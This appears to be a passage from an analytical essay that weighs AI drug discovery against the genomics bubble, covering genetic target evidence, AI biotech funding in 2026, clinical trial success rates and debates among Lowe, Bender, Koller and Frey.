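In 2010, Collins responded to disappointment with genomics by citing what he called the First Law of Technology: people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. Lowe's view is similar, in that he is pessimistic about the short term and optimistic about the long term. But any disappointment fits this law if one is willing to keep waiting for the long-term effects.

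Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) offer a better test in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They took a database of drug programmes and paired each target with the disease the drug was meant to treat. A pair had genetic support if variation in the gene for that target was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Among about 13,000 pairs that had reached human trials, those with genetic support went from Phase I to approval 2.6 times as often as those without it.

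The ratio varied with the type of evidence. It was 3.7 for diseases caused by faults in a single gene. For common diseases, researchers usually compare the DNA of very large numbers of people and look for variants that are more frequent in patients. These studies often identify a stretch of DNA but leave some doubt about which gene in it is responsible, and the ratio was higher when the gene was more certain. The size of a variant's effect made no clear difference, which is plausible because a variant may change the amount of a protein only slightly, while a drug can change it a great deal.

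In most areas of medicine, genetic support helped most in Phases II and III, which is where better targets ought to make a difference.

The overall failure rate has hardly moved, partly because few programmes have genetic support. Only 4.8% of the target and disease pairs in active trials had it, barely more than the 4.2% among abandoned pairs. Suppose that 10% of all programmes succeed, that 5% have genetic support, and that those with support succeed 2.6 times as often as those without. The success rates would then be about 24% with support and 9.3% without, so the supported programmes would lift the overall rate only from 9.3% to 10%.

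Drug programmes prompted by a genetic discovery were also slow, taking 13 years on average to reach a first trial and 21 to reach approval. In most cases, though, the genetic evidence came after the programme had begun. Of 38 approved pairs with support from population studies and a known approval date, 18 gained that support only in the year of approval or later. The study therefore gives good evidence that genetically supported targets do better, but weaker evidence that companies have done better by using genetics to choose targets.

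The figure of 2.6 does not mean that a gene linked to a disease is likely to yield a drug. Minikel and colleagues looked at type 2 diabetes, for which population studies had implicated 862 genes. Only three of these were targets of approved drugs based on such studies alone, compared with four of 19 genes linked to rare, single-gene forms of diabetes. At the rate for population studies, a purchase of 225 targets would yield less than one drug, although many of the 862 links are too recent for anyone to have made use of them.

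*Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* (2026) examines how far the result applies across drug development, and notes that other papers had cited the study almost 300 times by March 2026. It suggests that the figure has probably appeared even more often in pitches for new biotech companies.

### What the bubble paid for

Gisler and colleagues accept that investors were far too optimistic, but think the optimism had some benefits. They call the Human Genome Project a "social bubble", in which enthusiasts encourage one another to commit more money than a cost-benefit analysis would justify. Most investors lose money, but society may still benefit from what they funded. Competition from Venter's company Celera pushed the public project to take more risks, and the project finished in 2003, two years early. Sequencing also became much cheaper. In 1986 Gilbert had estimated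 that the first human genome would cost $3 billion, and by 2010 a company was preparing to sequence a person's genome for $5,000.

Gisler and colleagues also tried to separate the genomics bubble from the internet bubble by dividing the biotechnology index by the Nasdaq, which is full of technology shares. The ratio stayed roughly flat until the end of November 1999 and then rose sharply for three months. Genomics therefore had a bubble of its own, but biotechnology shares rose along with other technology shares for most of the boom.

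A single case can't show that the knowledge gained from bubbles generally makes up for the money investors lose. Private money also wasn't enough to make the knowledge public. Celera planned to restrict redistribution and commercial use of its data, while the public project released its sequences every day for anyone to use. The public project's first director, James Watson, had resigned in 1992 after opposing the government's attempt to patent genes.

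## Today's AI and how well the comparison holds

Celera tried to charge for data that a public project was giving away, and some AI companies now have a similar problem. They sell programs like AlphaFold, but researchers can get AlphaFold 2 and several similar programs for free. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out a shape in the laboratory could take years, while AlphaFold 2 takes minutes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*. AlphaFold 2 won Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, a Nobel Prize in 2024.

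In the September 2025 interview for The Chain, Bahl asked Lowe about start-ups that sell closed-source versions of AlphaFold. Bahl thought many of these versions were only slightly better than the free programs, and Lowe shared his doubts. Lowe accepted that the market is real but thought the free programs already serve it fairly well, so a seller has to offer something startling. "I don't think startling is fast and I don't think startling is cheap," he said. He expected bubbles to pop and leave "a lot of bad feelings", and he doubted that even the largest AI companies, such as OpenAI, had business models that could pay off. Lowe drew his own comparison with computer-aided design rather than with Celera.

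### What Lowe expects from AI

Lowe expects AI to take over more of what he calls grunt work. As a graduate student in the 1980s, he did tasks several times a day that machines now do. He thinks it is good that the definition of grunt work keeps widening, because this frees chemists for harder problems. After one talk, a listener asked him about the people who can't work at that level. Lowe replied that he had deliberately avoided the subject because many of their jobs are disappearing.

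Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, gives examples of how Nimbus Therapeutics, the company he runs, now uses AI. To fix a safety problem in a molecule, one team needed a model that predicts how acidic a compound is, and built it in nine days. In another project, coding agents helped rewrite a large piece of chemistry software in about a week, which might once have taken months.

Lowe thinks many of the most interesting problems have too little good data. He is excited about bifunctional molecules, which have two working ends joined by a linker. In one common design, one end binds the target protein and the other brings in the cell's machinery for destroying it. Small changes to the linker can have large effects that are very hard to predict. Machine learning ought to help eventually, he said, but chemists were still working mostly by trial and error, and many large companies were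 keeping their results private, hoping for an advantage.

Even a well-funded drug project produces little data. Montagu (2019) estimated in *Cats And The Future Of Machine Learning In Drug Discovery* that a team might make about a thousand compounds on the way to a drug candidate and measure all the important properties of only a few hundred. Face-recognition software, by comparison, was trained on a million photographs.

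Lowe made a broader version of this argument in reply to Andy Grove of Intel, who wanted drug discovery to learn from the chip industry's rapid progress. As Kazimi recalls it, Lowe answered that people did not build biology from the ground up and do not fully understand its rules, because it is the product of billions of years of evolution. Drug researchers are therefore still working out the kind of rules that chip designers already know. Lowe still accepts, in his Chemistry World column *In the pipeline from Derek Lowe*, that computers should be able to discover drugs from scratch, given enough understanding and computing power.

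Hassabis is far more hopeful, and suggested in 2025 that AI might help end disease. Lichtenberg reports that Hassabis wants to produce dozens of drugs a year and to build a "virtual cell", which would predict how a treatment will act before any patient takes it. Lowe told The Chain that AI would not help companies choose the right target or disease. He wasn't answering Hassabis, but if Lowe is right, AI can't end disease until researchers learn much more about what causes it. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Lowe's employer, Novartis, takes a middle position. She thinks AI could eventually cut five years from the average discovery time, but that companies will still have to run safety trials in people. Novartis is a partner of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis founded.

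### The record by late 2026

The bubble in AI drug discovery had not burst by November 2026. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May and $5 billion in November. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* also lists $311 million for Enveda and $237 million for Pathos AI. Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for a biotech start-up, Coefficient Bio, and OpenAI bought another, Orchestra Bio. Boltz, which gives its protein models away, raised $110 million and reported partnerships with six of the 20 largest drug companies. A company can evidently give its models away and still have paying customers, but Boltz is not the kind of closed business that Lowe doubted.

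His prediction could still come true. When Lowe discussed the last biotech boom with Bahl, he said that experienced people had tended to call its end too early, like the investors who bet against the stock market in early 1929 and lost heavily before the crash.

*AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, cites an estimate that Isomorphic's May round made up 87% of the venture capital raised for AI drug discovery in the first half of the year. Isomorphic hasn't yet shown what its drugs do in people. Hassabis first promised trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. When the company announced its November round, it was still reporting preclinical results.

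Other companies have many drugs in trials, but counts vary because regulators don't record whether a company used AI. In *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. These figures don't give a success rate, because many of the drugs had not had time to finish Phase II, and a drug can complete a trial and still fail it. Another tracker listed more than 173 AI-designed programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023, though some of that growth may come from looser use of the label.

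In January 2020, DSP-1181, a potential treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Exscientia and its Japanese partner had finished the exploratory research in under 12 months, compared with the usual time of about four and a half years. Two years later, the partner dropped the drug because it had not met the criteria of its Phase I study.

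Later failures had familiar causes. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for BEN-2293, an eczema treatment. The drug was safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not relieve itching or inflammation enough, and the company then announced up to 180 layoffs. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics had identified with AI but that never got beyond an early trial. Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment.

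Success rates give a fairer picture than individual cases. In 2024, researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the first analysis of these rates. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth presented its results as a sign that the benefits of AI were starting to show, and saw reason to expect more benefits in Phases II and III. Roland compared small companies' AI programmes with other programmes at companies of the same size over the latest three years.

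| | Passed Phase I | Passed Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, BCG (2024) | 80–90% | about 40% |
| AI programmes at small companies, Roland | 75% | similar to other small companies |
| All drugs, Norstella (2014–2023) | 47% | 28% |

The advantage in Phase I looks real. If 75% of all drugs passed Phase I and Norstella's other rates stayed the same, about 10.6 of every 100 candidates would become drugs, compared with 6.7 now. That would be a large gain for the industry, but 89% of candidates would still fail. AI may not explain all of the advantage, because many of Roland's programmes aimed at targets that biologists already knew, and those may bring fewer surprises in a first human trial.

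The Phase II figures are harder to interpret. BCG's researchers considered the 40% success rate similar to the historical average, although it is higher than Norstella's 28%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a financial data company, thinks early trial results justify the high valuations of AI biotechs. There have been too few trials to be so confident. If ten drugs each had the ordinary 28% chance of passing Phase II, there would still be about a 30% chance that four or more would pass, a success rate of at least 40%. Roland's more recent comparison found no advantage in Phase II, and too few drugs had gone through Phase III to analyse.

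Phase III trials of two drugs will provide better evidence. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a Phase II trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 11 to 186 millilitres. Only 67% of the high-dose group finished the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients across the trial stopped because of liver problems. The Phase III trial should be much more informative, with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment.

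Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in that trial on 9 September and called it the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, because Generate:Biomedicines had started a Phase III trial of GB-0895, an AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma, nine months earlier. Generate plans to enrol about 1,600 patients in two trials. Its chief executive describes the antibody as potentially the best in its class, so the company is mainly promising a better molecule. The rentosertib trial tests whether AI can find the right target, which is one of Lowe's harder questions.

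By the end of July 2026, trackers had found no AI-discovered drug with FDA approval. Scientific Computing also reports none, and contrasts this with how much AI has sped up early research.

### Why faster discovery may not produce more medicines

Andreas Bender, a chemist at Cambridge, had also compared AI with earlier technologies. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2021), he called AI the third wave of computers in drug discovery, after waves in the 1980s and 2000. He showed the 1981 Fortune cover and a 2001 forecast that the number of drug targets would grow at least tenfold.

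In 2026 Bender led an article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery on why AI has had so little effect on the industry's productivity. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, describes the argument in *AI in Drug R&D*. Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success at each stage of development. Raising the chance of success in trials helped most, especially around Phase II, yet much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that bind to a target. Researchers have plenty of data on binding and can measure it quickly. Public databases already hold more than a million molecules that act on some target, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market.

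The introduction to Chemistry World's *Robots queuing up to fail* makes the same complaint, that claims of an AI revolution in drug discovery miss the biggest problem.

More data won't necessarily help. Bender and his co-authors stress what one of them, Jack Scannell, calls predictive validity, meaning how well a laboratory measurement predicts what will happen in patients. If a test in cells is a poor guide to the disease, a model that predicts the test results perfectly will still select bad drugs. Data from different laboratories are also hard to combine, because small differences in method can change the result.

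Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, largely agrees, although her business depends on AI succeeding. In the essay that Shaywitz discusses, she says that AI has become good at making keys, but often for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug-target pairings in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Koller also points out that a drug can fail even when its target is right, because too little of it reaches the tissue or the trial was badly designed. That is another reason to doubt Lowe's remark that the target is wrong "80 something percent of the time".

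AI can speed up clinical trials, but only a little so far. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports that researchers at Tufts University estimated AI agents could cut about ten weeks from the clinical development of a cancer drug. That is roughly 2% of the eight to ten years that human testing usually takes. Most of that time is spent recruiting patients, treating them and waiting for the outcomes.

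### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that "AI" is too vague a term to compare with anything. Pat Walters, a computational chemist, argued this in 2018 in Practical Cheminformatics' *AI in Drug Discovery*. He was answering Allan Jordan, not Lowe; Jordan had compared AI with the hype over computer-aided design. Walters preferred to discuss particular uses of machine learning because their results differed so much. One method cut the time for a quantum calculation from more than two days to under a second. Merck's deep learning models for predicting the properties of molecules explained only about four percentage points more of the variation than the company's usual method.

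Lowe's comparison holds up fairly well against this objection, because he usually says which kind of AI he means. He doubts chatbots, likes models trained on proteins, and thinks programs for planning chemical reactions need better data. He is less careful when he says "AI" won't help with the big questions.

Montagu, who was running the drug company HotSpot Therapeutics, accepted the comparison with genomics but found it encouraging. AI in 2019 reminded him of the early 2000s, when people were sure that something good would come of all the new data. Something did, but much later than they expected, and the companies that profited were the ones that turned the data into medicines. This is close to Lowe's own view. Montagu also named advances he was counting on over the next ten years, including cheaper ways to make compounds on demand and more realistic models of how a drug binds, so readers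 can check his optimism in 2029. But genomics is only one precedent, and combinatorial chemistry never came close to delivering on the scale its sellers had promised.

Brendan Frey, a co-founder of the AI company Deep Genomics, thinks AI should be judged by how fast it is improving, rather than by the number of drugs in trials. In *Why AI for drug discovery will far exceed current expectations*, Frey (2025) points out that speech recognition and computer chess were poor for years, then improved suddenly after researchers changed the underlying methods and used far more data. In his view, early AI companies failed because each of their programs solved one part of the problem, while a good drug requires getting many things right at once. He expects newer models, trained on trillions of data points, to do better, and AI to outpace humans at drug discovery within ten years.

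Frey is right that trial results are out of date by the time they arrive. The FDA gave rentosertib orphan drug status, which is for rare-disease treatments, in February 2023, so its Phase III trial is testing a molecule that Insilico designed more than three years ago. Trial results so far therefore provide little evidence about the best AI of 2026.

His examples are less convincing. A chess program gets a result within minutes and can play millions of games. Koller makes a similar point about programming, where a computer can test code almost immediately. Drug developers may wait years for one result, so AI could improve very quickly at everything except predicting which drugs will help patients.

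### Language models and new knowledge

Bahl also objected that AI keeps improving. Lowe replied that language models were mostly getting better at producing "convincing bullshit". He compared them to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, which contains every truth along with countless errors. The models could filter out the gibberish, he said, but not the errors that sound right. He also proposed a law of conservation of knowledge, under which a model that rearranges existing texts may draw attention to something people have overlooked but cannot create knowledge.

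Lowe was wrong to say that language models cannot create knowledge, because by then they had already helped to do so in mathematics. In 2023 Google DeepMind applied its FunSearch system, in which a language model writes short programs and the system tests them, to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid without any three lying in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger set than any known before. In May 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which works in a similar way, found how to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

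His argument about drugs doesn't depend on that claim. A mathematical result follows from assumptions that mathematicians already have, so a model can find one without measuring anything. But a model can't work out the cause of Alzheimer's from the existing literature if nobody has yet made the observations that would reveal it. Mathematicians can also quickly tell a correct result from a convincing error. A computer can check a new cap set almost at once, but each patient in Insilico's trial has to take rentosertib for a year.

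Lowe still goes too far when he says that AI won't help choose targets. A model that reasons well could suggest more informative experiments, or make better use of evidence that companies already have. For example, drug programmes with genetic support succeed more often, but few programmes have it. If AI led companies to use genetic evidence more, their success rate could rise without any new discovery about disease, though it would take years of trials to find out whether the targets were good ones.
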